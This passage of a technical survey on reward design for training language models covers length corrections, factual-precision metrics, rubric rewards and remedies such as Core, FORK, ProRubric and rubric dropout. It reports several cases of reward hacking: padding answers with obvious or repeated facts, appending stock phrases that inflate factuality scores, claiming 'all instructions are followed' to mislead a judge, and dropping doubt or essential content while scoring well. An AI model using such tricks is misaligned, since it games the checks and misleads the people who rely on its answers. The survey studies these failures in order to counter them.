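Adjusting for length moves GPT-5.1 from first place to last. The adjustment removes the average advantage of writing more, but it penalizes useful and useless text equally. An answer that needs 5,000 characters loses about 18 points even if every sentence is useful. The penalty per 500 characters also varies widely between versions of the benchmark, from 0.20 points on HealthBench Consensus to 3.92 on HealthBench Hard, so a developer can't reuse a rate from another benchmark.

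### What a length correction can disturb

A policy that is no longer rewarded for length may exploit something else. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with and without a length penalty. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, but it also raised the model's stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowered its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have concluded that the penalty worked. Larger models may respond differently, but any model can easily shorten an answer by cutting expressions of doubt.

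Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all answers pooled, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same request, however, four of the five models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before the correction. Training and selection often compare answers to the same request, so the pooled figure was the wrong one to use. *One Bias After Another* describes a similar reversal, in which corrected reward models score concise wrong answers above correct ones.

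Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of test answers can't show whether a correction removed a bias or merely moved it. To find out, the developer has to train a policy or select answers with the corrected reward, then examine the resulting answers. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), alongside correctness. They surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias, and none reported enough evidence to show that its method had succeeded.

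Length corrections are also poorly suited to a quality floor. Their designers were mostly dealing with models that write too much, but an agent rewarded for efficiency already gains by writing less. If its quality floor used the HealthBench adjustment, every 500 characters it left out would save tokens and add about three points to its quality score. If the formula has no minimum length, a 100-character reply would get an 11-point bonus. A developer worried about padding could deduct points above a generous length and add none below it.

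### Counting true claims

Counting facts seems more demanding than counting words, since a claim counts only if it is true. The usual method is to break an answer into short factual claims and check each against a reference source. Factual precision is the share of claims that the source supports.

In *CORE* (2024), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues point out that a biography of Joe Biden that repeated "Biden is a human" ten times would get a perfect score on a precision metric such as the widely used FActScore. To test whether models could learn this trick, they trained some to write obvious facts and others to repeat easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model normally scored 54.0% on biographies with FActScore. After being trained to write obvious facts, it scored 83.0%, and even GPT-2 reached 82.2%.

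Their remedy, Core, filters the claims before anyone checks them. It needs a list of statements true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists" for biographies. A model then estimates how likely each claim in the answer is, given those statements. The claim's weight is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a near-certain claim weighs almost nothing and a claim with a 1% chance weighs about 4.6. Core then selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim logically implies another, which removes paraphrases. A cap on the weights removes the obvious claims.

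A short constructed answer shows the arithmetic. Suppose a review of the supply contract makes five claims:

- The contract renews for two years at a time.
- The firm can prevent renewal with thirty days' notice.
- The firm is liable for the supplier's losses.
- That liability has an upper limit.
- Invoices fall due after thirty days.

The second claim is false because the contract requires ninety days' notice, and the fourth is false because the liability has no limit. The other three are true, so precision is 3 out of 5. The agent then adds five obvious statements, such as "this document is a contract", and five rewordings of the renewal term. A Core-style filter would discard the obvious statements and keep only one of the six claims about renewal.

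| Version | Claims | True claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Padded | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| Padded, then filtered | 5 | 3 | 60% |

Before filtering, the padded review would meet a minimum of 80% precision or a minimum of ten true claims. It would still mislead the firm about the notice period and the liability, the two facts most likely to cost it money.

Core worked in much the same way in the experiments. The filter cut the score of the Mistral model trained on obvious facts from 83.0% to 36.2%, below the 49.6% that ordinary biographies scored with the filter. It also lowered the score for ordinary answers to medical questions from 83.4% to 71.3%, so a developer who adds it has to choose a new threshold. Jiang and colleagues caution that it won't stop every trick and that it depends on the accuracy of the models that compare claims.

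Precision never penalises omissions, so it can't measure completeness even after filtering. An agent can delete the two false claims and score 3 out of 3, or keep only the renewal term and score 1 out of 1, and Core would leave both scores unchanged. Requiring a minimum number of true claims after filtering would rule out the one-claim review, but the agent could reach that minimum with registered addresses, company numbers and signing dates, which are all true, distinct and hard to guess. Core gives more weight to surprising facts, which aren't necessarily the ones that matter to a client.

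Precision is also a poor measure of whether a whole answer is safe to rely on. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, OpenAI found that individual claims from GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than those from GPT-5.4. Yet its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response. If every claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with five claims is free of errors 77% of the time, and one with ten claims only 60% of the time. Requiring a minimum number of claims can therefore raise the chance that a reader encounters an error.

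### Stock phrases that raise factuality scores

Some automatic metrics give credit for sentences that state no facts. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six metrics that score whether a summary agrees with its source document. They built the phrase "the document discusses" from word pairs that were common in high-scoring summaries. They also tried a sentence asserting that the summary follows from the document.

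On four of the six metrics, these phrases alone scored more than 0.2 points higher than the real summaries. Adding them to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its factual errors. In one hand-picked example, the score of a statement about the PlayStation 4's release date rose from 0.33 to 0.76. An agent trained against such a metric could learn to end every contract review with "this review reflects the terms of the agreement".

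The most robust metric was GPT-4o-mini, a general language model, prompted to rate consistency. The phrases hardly affected its scores, but it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the document. When Ramprasad and Wallace gave it altered documents that contradicted well-known facts, it scored the unsupported summary above the supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for unaltered documents. The rate is low, but the errors would tend to fall on unusual documents. For example, a judge relying on prior knowledge that indemnity clauses are usually mild may accept "clause 9 is standard" even when the contract contradicts it.

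### When a minimum amount is still useful

A low minimum length can catch nearly empty answers. An eight-word reply can't report on ten contract clauses, and a program can flag it without a judge. The developer could collect the shortest reviews that lawyers consider complete and set the minimum somewhat below their length. This would catch blank outputs, replies that break off halfway, and an agent that has learned to write "no issues found" for every contract.

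The minimum-length alarm works best when it is kept out of the reward. If the agent loses reward for setting it off, training will favour adding words until the alarm stops, and the developer will lose the warning. If the alarm is used only for monitoring, the developer can use the share of reviews below the minimum to detect that an efficiency reward has become too strong. Someone who can check the log should look at each flagged review, because a short reply may also be an honest refusal or a complete answer to a small question.

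Sometimes the user asks for a specific amount, such as a 500-word summary or a list of five suppliers. The developer can then enforce the number directly, but has to judge the content separately, because an agent could reach five by inventing suppliers.

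## Measuring whether required content is present

A rubric lists the specific things a response should contain, so it is harder to satisfy with filler than a count of words or claims. A contract review can't meet the criterion "warns that clause 9 makes the firm liable without limit" by reporting company numbers and signing dates. But a policy trained against a rubric can cover more of the list and still give worse answers overall.

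### From a checklist to a number

Written as a formula, the rubric reward that Mahmoud and colleagues use is:

*score = (weight of desired properties present + weight of faults avoided) ÷ total weight*

Faults carry negative weights, but the formula ignores the minus signs. Suppose the rubric for the supply contract gives 3 points each for addressing clauses 7 and 9 and 1 point for each of the other eight, for a total of 14. One fault, "makes a statement that the contract contradicts", has a weight of −2, which brings the total weight to 16. HealthBench instead subtracts the points for any fault and divides by the positive points alone.

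| Review | Crediting avoided faults | Subtracting faults |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses all ten clauses accurately | 16/16 = 1.00 | 14/14 = 1.00 |
| Comments on all ten, but calls clause 9 standard | 14/16 = 0.88 | 12/14 = 0.86 |
| Explains clauses 7 and 9 accurately, omits the rest | 8/16 = 0.50 | 6/14 = 0.43 |
| Blank | 2/16 = 0.13 | 0/14 = 0.00 |

The second review calls the firm's most dangerous clause standard, yet it scores far above the third, which explains both clauses that could hurt the firm. The judge made no mistake, because the second review does address clause 9 and the judge deducted the points for the false statement. With a floor of 0.75, the second review would pass and the third would fail under either formula.

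The choice of formula also changes what a threshold means. A blank review commits no faults, so the first formula gives it some credit. When Mahmoud and colleagues rescored an untrained model's HealthBench answers to credit avoided faults, the average rose from 0.212 to 0.474. With a floor of 0.4, that model would pass only under the new scoring.

### Better judging, worse answers

Judges sometimes credit criteria that a response doesn't meet, but Mahmoud and colleagues also studied what happens when the judge applies the rubric well. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 12,519 medical questions, using a judge that agreed with their reference panel on 92% of criteria.

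They then compared the trained and untrained models' answers to 500 questions in two ways. First, the three models on the panel graded the answers with the rubric. Then the same three models scored each answer without the rubric, from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. This second comparison used every pair of answers in both orders, to cancel out any bias toward the answer shown first.

The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. Both methods produced a winner on 432 prompts. On 304 of those, the trained model won with the rubric and the untrained model won without it, while the reverse happened on only 8.

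Judges who had not seen the rubric agreed that the trained model covered more, so the extra coverage was at least partly real. Their completeness scores rose by 1.07 points, from 4.56 to 5.63. But conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and safety by 0.15, and the overall score fell from 4.91 to 3.89. An evaluation that set a floor only on completeness would have counted the trained model as improved.

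The overall score fell less when the training judge was stronger. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with a weak judge and 0.95 with a strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with a weak judge and 0.31 with a strong one. Even the science model trained with the strong judge won only 37.6% of comparisons with its untrained version when they were judged without a rubric.

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the same reversal with the same starting model and medical dataset but a different training judge. After training, answers satisfied 35.7% of the rubric, up from 22.6%, and their average length had grown from 2,432 to 9,195 characters. A rubric-free judge preferred the trained model's answers only 3.1% of the time. One of the trained model's answers, on whether allergies cause coughing, signs off with good wishes, then continues with new sections that largely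 repeat the same advice, signing off three times in all.

### Why the score and the quality separate

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest the cause is what rubrics leave out. They used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics, and found that presence criteria held 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. A rubric writer can list what a good answer should contain, but not every way it could go wrong. For clause 9, the writer can easily add the criterion "says that the liability is unlimited". But a review could wrongly describe that liability as capped, mutual, limited to negligence or covered by insurance, and a rubric that listed those four errors would still miss others.

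| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Makes no incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
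| Avoids something specified | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

Disclaimers improved most. One typical criterion is that the response advises consulting a healthcare provider before acting, and one stock sentence meets it for almost any medical question.

A list can earn credit despite its errors. If a criterion requires at least three symptoms, a list of ten with seven wrong still meets it. Only a criterion that checks for the absence of wrong symptoms would penalize the seven errors.

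Mahmoud and colleagues also suggest that a model can satisfy style criteria with long, heavily formatted answers. Those criteria improved by only 5.7 points, however, so formatting contributed little to the gain in this run. When each category's improvement is multiplied by its weight, specific facts account for nearly half of the total gain and disclaimers for about a fifth. Much of what the model learned to add was therefore material that the rubric was intended to reward.

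The added material still introduced errors. Over training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question at different stages of training, so that differences in question difficulty would not distort the results. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), make more claims (0.44) and make more incorrect claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were wrong showed no such correlation, so the extra errors seem to come mainly from making more claims.

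A judge can also accept a general statement as meeting a specific requirement. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires a question about where the patient lives. The response contains no such question, only a statement that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

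To measure how common this was, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had earned credit and used a model to delete the content that met the criterion, leaving the general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. These rates are close to the 80% false-credit rate in the earlier worked example, but they cover only criteria that the judge had already credited once, so the rate across all criteria could be lower. Wording the criteria more tightly is part of the remedy. For example, "considers the patient's location" could become "asks for the patient's location".

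### How far the evidence goes

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the cause is correlational. They trained each configuration only once, so the results don't show how much a second run would differ. They also used language models in place of people throughout. They checked the panel against medical and science experts, but only on whether responses met individual criteria. Agreement on those criteria doesn't establish that a doctor or patient would prefer the shorter answer.

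The instructions to the rubric-free judges may also have favoured the untrained model. The judges were instructed to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is sensible for medical advice, but it partly determines in advance how the judges weigh coverage against accuracy.

Such instructions can matter a lot. One model that Ryu and colleagues trained with a modified reward beat the untrained model in 14.3% of comparisons under these instructions and 65.2% under a different set. They left models trained on ordinary rubric scores out of the second set of comparisons because those models had done so badly in the first.

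*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* supports the medical result with its own instructions and two other judges. These judges preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of the pairs where they reached a stable decision. In science, one preferred the untrained model 90% of the time and the other 1%. In writing, both nearly always preferred the trained model. The reversal is therefore best established for medical advice. The experiments did not include contract review, where, as in medicine, one false statement can outweigh many correct ones.

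### Adding criteria for what to leave out

If rubrics neglect faults, a natural fix is to add criteria that check that faults are absent. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this while training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. In early runs, the model misled the judge by adding statements such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. The researchers then added the same two criteria to every rubric. One required a clean response without oddities such as long self-evaluations, and the other required the last sentence to be complete.

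Their example is a request for five number jokes for a kindergarten class. Without the two criteria, the trained model explained after each joke which requirements it met, then revised one joke and reprinted the whole set, more than once. With the criteria, it wrote five jokes and stopped. He et al. report that the criteria fully solved the problem, but they support this with sample answers rather than counts.

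Ryu and colleagues had much less success with a similar idea. They added two general criteria to each medical rubric, requiring every part of the response to be necessary and every claim to be correct. They also tried raising the weights of existing absence criteria and having a model write new criteria throughout training.

| Training reward | Win rate against untrained model | Average length (characters) |
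|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rubric score | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Two general criteria added | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Absence criteria weighted more heavily | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| New criteria added during training | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Two general questions asked about each sentence | 44.0% | 4,312 |
| FORK, the full method | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Under the general criteria, responses did slightly worse on the faults that the rubrics already listed, meeting 34.0% of the original absence criteria, compared with 37.2% under the ordinary score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem more to adding up criteria than to missing penalties, and also found that changing the weights didn't help.

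The size of the penalty is one likely reason the outcomes differed. In He and colleagues' setup, a response earned a reward only if it met every criterion, so a single self-evaluation lost the model the whole reward. Under a weighted sum, a response can make up the loss by adding content. In the contract rubric, a false statement loses two points, and commenting on two routine clauses earns them back. A criterion that covers the whole answer also gives little guidance to a model that already fails it. If a review contains twenty unnecessary sentences and the model removes ten, the review still fails "every part is needed".

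The more successful rewards in the table judge each sentence separately. Precision here means the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and recall is the ordinary rubric score. Ryu and colleagues combine them as:

*reward = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

Suppose a contract review has a recall of 0.88, and 8 of its 20 sentences are necessary and correct, so its precision is 0.40. Its reward is then 0.55. Deleting ten of the useless sentences raises precision to 0.80 and the reward to 0.84. Adding a useless sentence always lowers the reward, no matter how much of the rubric the review covers.

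Even a basic version of this, which asked a judge whether each sentence was necessary and correct, won 44.0% of comparisons. Asking much the same two questions about the whole response had produced a win rate of 4.3%. FORK uses a more careful test of necessity, in which each criterion has one point of credit, split equally among the sentences that address it, and a sentence counts as necessary if its total credit is high enough. If ten sentences address the renewal term, each gets a tenth of a point from that criterion. The resulting model met slightly less of the rubric than the ordinary one (32.5% compared with 35.7%), but the rubric-free judge rated its answers more complete.

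Adding an effective penalty reversed the decline, which strengthens the case that missing penalties cause much of it. But FORK still relies on the rubric to determine what is necessary. If the supply contract's definitions contain an unusual warranty that no criterion mentions, FORK can count a sentence warning the firm about it as unnecessary.

FORK also targets padding, which is less of a problem in an agent rewarded for brevity. Such an agent could get full marks for precision by writing ten short, true stock sentences, each matched to a criterion like "addresses clause 1".

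### What absence criteria cost, and how a policy can game them

A criteria writer can often write presence criteria from the request and a good answer to it, but writing useful absence criteria also requires knowing what models get wrong. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), criteria writers learn this by reading several model responses. They then restate in their own words what the user wants and why before writing any criteria. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes a medical system that keeps a continually updated store of errors from earlier responses and checks new responses against it. The system also penalises responses that contain few distinct pieces of information for their length.

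Criteria also need revising during training, because a policy can learn to avoid the wording of a criterion while keeping the fault. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite penalties as training proceeds. Each rewritten penalty must keep the same point value but catch subtler versions of the fault, including some in responses that narrowly escaped the old wording. A stricter penalty can lower the score of an unchanged response, so a quality floor set under the old wording no longer corresponds to the same quality.

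Absence criteria are also harder to judge. A judge can confirm that a review mentions the renewal term by finding one passage, but it has to check every statement against the contract to confirm that none is false. If it misses an error, the review wrongly gets credit. Ryu and colleagues compared candidate judges with the majority view of three stronger models. Their chosen judge's correlation with that majority was 0.72 on whether responses met rubric criteria and 0.70 on factual correctness, but only 0.53 on whether a sentence was necessary.

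An agent can most easily avoid errors by saying little. For example, a stock caveat about legal risk meets a criterion against false statements, but a contract review that analyses clause 7 and misstates the notice period does not. If the agent is also rewarded for using fewer tokens, both parts of its reward favour the vague caveat.

The developer can counter this by pairing the absence criterion with presence criteria that only a specific finding can meet, such as "states that the firm must give ninety days' notice to stop the renewal". Somebody has to read each contract before writing criteria like that. This is practical for a fixed set of training contracts that lawyers have already reviewed, but not for a new contract, because the rubric would need to contain the findings that the firm is asking for.

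## Combining checklist items so that easy ones cannot replace the essential one

The supply-contract rubric gives three points each to clauses 7 and 9 and one point to each of the other eight clauses. A review that covers everything except clause 9 earns 11 of the 14 points, or 0.79, and passes a minimum score of 0.75, even though it doesn't tell the firm about its unlimited liability. A review that explains clause 9 but leaves out three routine clauses gets the same score.

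In a weighted sum, points for easy items make up for points lost on the item that matters most, which is called compensation. This can happen even when the judge marks every item correctly, so a better judge won't solve it.

### What a weighted sum rewards

A weighted sum gives each item a fixed number of points, however hard the item is to satisfy. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that in a medical rubric, correctly deciding how urgently a patient needs care can add no more points than a reminder to drink fluids. A language model can easily write the reminder, but the decision takes clinical reasoning that it doesn't reliably have. Training a model on the sum therefore doesn't favor the decision over the reminder.

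The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical questions, each with a rubric of roughly 20 to 30 items. They then gave each model two scores out of 100. Coverage measures how well the answers meet HealthBench's own criteria for each question, which resemble the criteria used in training. Appropriateness measures whether the answers get the decision right for the particular user, based on separate criteria that practising physicians wrote and that the models never trained on.

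With ordinary weighted sums, the smaller model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the smaller model's training and tested the model along the way, most of the drop came early, with appropriateness falling from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.

In one test case, the user writes only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replies with 10,890 characters but fails both of the physicians' criteria, which extra information about fevers does not help it meet. To meet one, the reply must include an emergency referral that isn't so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. To meet the other, it must either ask for the information needed to judge the urgency or give advice for each likely situation.

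A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did this scoring. Its agreement with physicians on such criteria was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician, so it is only a reasonable stand-in. The problem's apparent severity also depended on the judge. One from the same family as the training judge measured the smaller model's fall in appropriateness as 8.2 points instead of 28.1.

### Groups that count only when they are complete

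The study's alternative, ProRubric, sorts each checklist's items into two to five groups before training. An answer earns the combined weight of a group's items only if it satisfies every one of them. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition that voids the group's credit whatever else the answer contains.

For example, one training prompt comes from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original rubric has 32 items worth 233 points, including 10 points for listing urgent warning signs and 7 for describing whiplash. ProRubric combines them into four groups: recognising the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer fails the emergency group if it doesn't advise urgent medical evaluation or if it presents the situation as non-urgent, even if it includes everything else in the group.

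Grouping changes what the policy gains by improving on each item. Suppose a group has four equally weighted items, which hold independently of one another. The policy satisfies the essential item 30% of the time and each of the three easy ones 95% of the time. In a sum, each item is a quarter of the reward, so the reward rises at a rate of 0.25 as the policy gets better at any of them. In a group, the rate for an item is the probability that all the others hold:

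- *essential item: 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.86*
- *each easy item: 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.27*

The easy items add about as much to the score as they did before, but improving on the essential item now adds more than three times as much as improving on an easy one. If the group is one of several, its share of the total weight reduces all these figures by the same factor.

The drawback is that an incomplete group earns nothing, which can leave the policy with little to learn from. The training algorithm samples eight answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the others. In this example, at least one of the eight completes the group 91% of the time. If the policy satisfied the essential item only 2% of the time, that figure would be 13%, and the policy would learn nothing about the group from most prompts. Similarly, when the researchers merged each whole checklist into a single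 group, all eight answers got the same reward for about two thirds of prompts, and coverage was lower than with several groups.

### Which change made the difference

The researchers also changed other parts of the training, to see whether adding up the items was really to blame. These are the results for the smaller model, averaged over three runs:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
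|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical items weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Same items in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
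| ProRubric with partial credit for groups | 36.3 | 35.1 |

Grouping the items without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shortening the answers recovered almost none, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. Tripling the weight of critical items and giving formatting and duplicate items no weight didn't help either.

A strong KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting away from the starting model, mostly prevented learning, although it seems to work much better. Coverage ended up less than two points above the untrained model's. A weaker penalty worked well only in combination with groups. With that penalty, ProRubric reached 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, while the weighted sum reached 27.9 and 27.7. A developer who cares most about the right decision may prefer ProRubric with the weaker penalty to ProRubric alone.

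Giving partial credit within a group did about as well as scoring the group all or nothing, and so did a judge that read the whole checklist and gave one overall score. The differences of two or three points between these versions are within the variation from run to run, so the results don't show that a group has to be all or nothing. None of the better rewards scores each item alone and adds up the results.

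The researchers also tried a much simpler method, fine-tuning the model to imitate example answers released with the same rubric dataset. This model scored 66.3 on appropriateness, higher than with any of these rewards, and matched ProRubric on HealthBench, which suggests that the training data wasn't the problem. But imitation lowered the larger model's score on a test of graduate-level science questions by 12 points, while both kinds of rubric training raised it by about seven.

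### Where grouping falls short

ProRubric's 36.8 is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The researchers describe this as a trade-off, because the untrained model gives cautious answers that fail most of the rubric's requirements. But it also reflects a gap in the method, because points from different groups are still added together. In the car-accident rubric, an answer that fails the emergency group and completes the other three earns 174 of 233 points, or 0.75. The method also still rewards adding material. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 11,700 under the weighted sum and 3,000 before training. Two judges compared ProRubric's answers with the untrained model's without seeing a rubric. One preferred the untrained model's answers in 33% of decided pairs, and the other in 80%.

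The benefit also depends on the kind of task. The researchers used four general criteria, such as whether an answer deals with the main request first and avoids repetition, to compare four domains:

| Domain | Change in appropriateness, weighted sum | Change in appropriateness, ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

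Many of the medical items give credit for a mention, which takes little effort. Science items are harder to satisfy that way because they require work such as deriving a particular quantity. But a science answer can still gain points by adding correct material that nobody asked for, which makes it repetitive. Grouping the science items without rewriting them recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. The researchers don't know why writing improves. The science rubrics also have about 7 items each, while the others have 27 to 32, so four domains aren't enough to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the rubric's structure.

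Grouping can be the wrong choice when a user wants an exhaustive list. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions that rewards breadth, ProRubric scored 61.1, below the weighted sum's 62.9. A contract review is an intermediate case because the firm needs all ten clauses checked and the two dangerous ones explained.

### Compensation and missing penalties

Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar reversal and attributed it to rubrics that don't cover faults well enough. Missing penalties explain why an answer can add errors and irrelevant material without losing points. They don't explain why an answer can leave out the essential decision and still score well, which happens because points from other items compensate for the omission.

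*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers a rough way to compare compensation and missing penalties as explanations for the loss in appropriateness. Grouping the existing items raised appropriateness by 8.9 points without adding a requirement, so missing penalties can't account for that gain. The researchers also added one general item to every rubric, which asked the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. Under the ordinary sum, this raised appropriateness by 8.2 points, to 34.2, which compensation can't easily account for. ProRubric with the added item raised appropriateness to 43.1, higher than either change alone, but 11 points of the original loss remain unexplained.

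The added item covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria, so the 8.2 points probably overstate the effect of a general penalty. The training judge was also unreliable on this item. A stronger judge disagreed with about half of the training judge's failing verdicts on the untrained model's answers.

The explanations also interact. As the previous section showed, a policy can offset a penalty inside a sum by scoring well on other items, so designers need both to add the missing penalty and to prevent the policy from offsetting it.

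If an agent loses reward for every token, compensation (easy items making up for a missing essential one) is probably a bigger concern than padding. The agent has little reason to add unnecessary text, but it has a strong reason to skip the item that takes the most work.

### Making some items depend on others

Groups treat all their items alike, but sometimes one item only makes sense if another holds. A recommendation to negotiate a cap on liability is worth little in a review that never says the liability is unlimited. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, use a language model to map such prerequisites for each rubric before training. They then reduce the score of any item whose prerequisite seems to be missing:

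*adjusted score = item's own score × (p + (1 − p) × k)*

Here p is the prerequisite's score and k is the share of credit the item keeps if the prerequisite is absent. The value of k is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the item applies only if the prerequisite holds. For example, a penalty for omitting a medical disclaimer applies only if the answer gives medical advice.

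Suppose the judge gives the recommendation a score of 0.9 but gives the item "says that the liability is unlimited" only 0.1. If that item is a strong prerequisite for the recommendation, the recommendation's adjusted score is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25.

Lv and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and tested them on medical, writing and legal benchmarks. Using their method instead of a plain sum raised the average score from 66.4 to 72.6 for one model and from 66.6 to 73.9 for the other. The first model's legal reasoning score rose from 68.4 to 75.2. A stricter version, which removed all credit when a prerequisite failed, did worse than the plain sum, at about 64 for both models. Under the stricter version, one mistaken "no" from an unreliable judge removes the credit for everything that depends on that item.

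These are rubric scores, so they could hide the kind of decline that the physicians' criteria revealed. In a blind comparison, people preferred the new method's answers in 72.9% of decided pairs, but they judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, not their factual accuracy.

The study also suggests that the rule works better in code than in the wording of the items. When Lv and colleagues wrote the prerequisites into the text of each item and added up the scores as usual, the average across both models was 70.2. When they kept the items separate and applied the rule in code, it was 73.3. Judges often make mistakes on combined requirements. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases of false credit, and in 36% of them the judge had accepted a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some. ProRubric is open to this error because its judge gives one verdict on a whole group.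 A developer would probably do better to have the judge mark each item and let a program decide whether the group is complete.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule to train models to answer questions about images. Each checklist item is labeled essential or additional. An answer earns no reward if it fails any essential item or only partly meets two or more of them, so additional items can't make up for those failures. The trained models scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average across 15 benchmarks than models rewarded only for the final answer. That comparison doesn't isolate the rule's effect, because the training also used programs to check many of the items, which reduced undeserved credit.

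*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes a related approach used by StitchCUDA, a system that combines a rubric with a test of whether the code works, so that an answer gains nothing by meeting the rubric superficially. Contract analysis has no such test, but a program could still check the log and give the review credit for clause 9 only if the agent opened it.

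### Dropping items at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the items unchanged but removes a random share of them from the reward at every training step. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining items, so their scores stay comparable. This is meant to keep a policy from relying on a trick for satisfying one item, since that item often won't count.

They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and, throughout training, tested them on questions from other benchmarks, scored by both the training judge and a stronger one. Without dropout, the stronger judge's scores for the largest model peaked and then fell, while the training judge's medical scores kept rising. Dropping about half the checklist items reduced the later decline. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, the stronger judge's medical score was 30.1 with dropout and 28.2 without it,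 and its science score was 57.4 with dropout and 50.4 without it. The peaks were about the same in both cases. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it.

On medical questions, dropping 20% to 50% of the rubric items improved results, but dropping 60% made them slightly worse than dropping none. Yang and colleagues also tested giving more weight to the items on which the sampled answers differ most. This scored 27.0, worse than using the unchanged rubric.

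Random dropping works less well when several items cover the same requirement. If three items all reward a clear structure and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only one time in eight. Block Dropout groups items with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so the structure requirement disappears half the time. It added another 0.8 to 2.8 points across the two domains and three model sizes. Nearly all these results come from a single training run per setting, so the smaller differences may be noise.

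Dropout doesn't stop compensation, because the reward still sums the remaining items. It also leaves each item's relative value unchanged on average. It works by making the reward noisier, most of all when one answer beats the others because of a single heavily weighted item. The noise is useful if that item rewards a formatting trick. But it also affects an answer that is better because it explains clause 9, and nothing rewards that explanation on steps when the clause 9 item is dropped. Yang and colleagues suggested a version that never drops certain items, but did not test it.

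A developer who combines dropout with a quality floor should therefore keep the essential items in every step and check the floor against the full rubric. This needn't add judge calls, because Yang and colleagues' judge already marks all the items in one call.

### Revising the rubric during training

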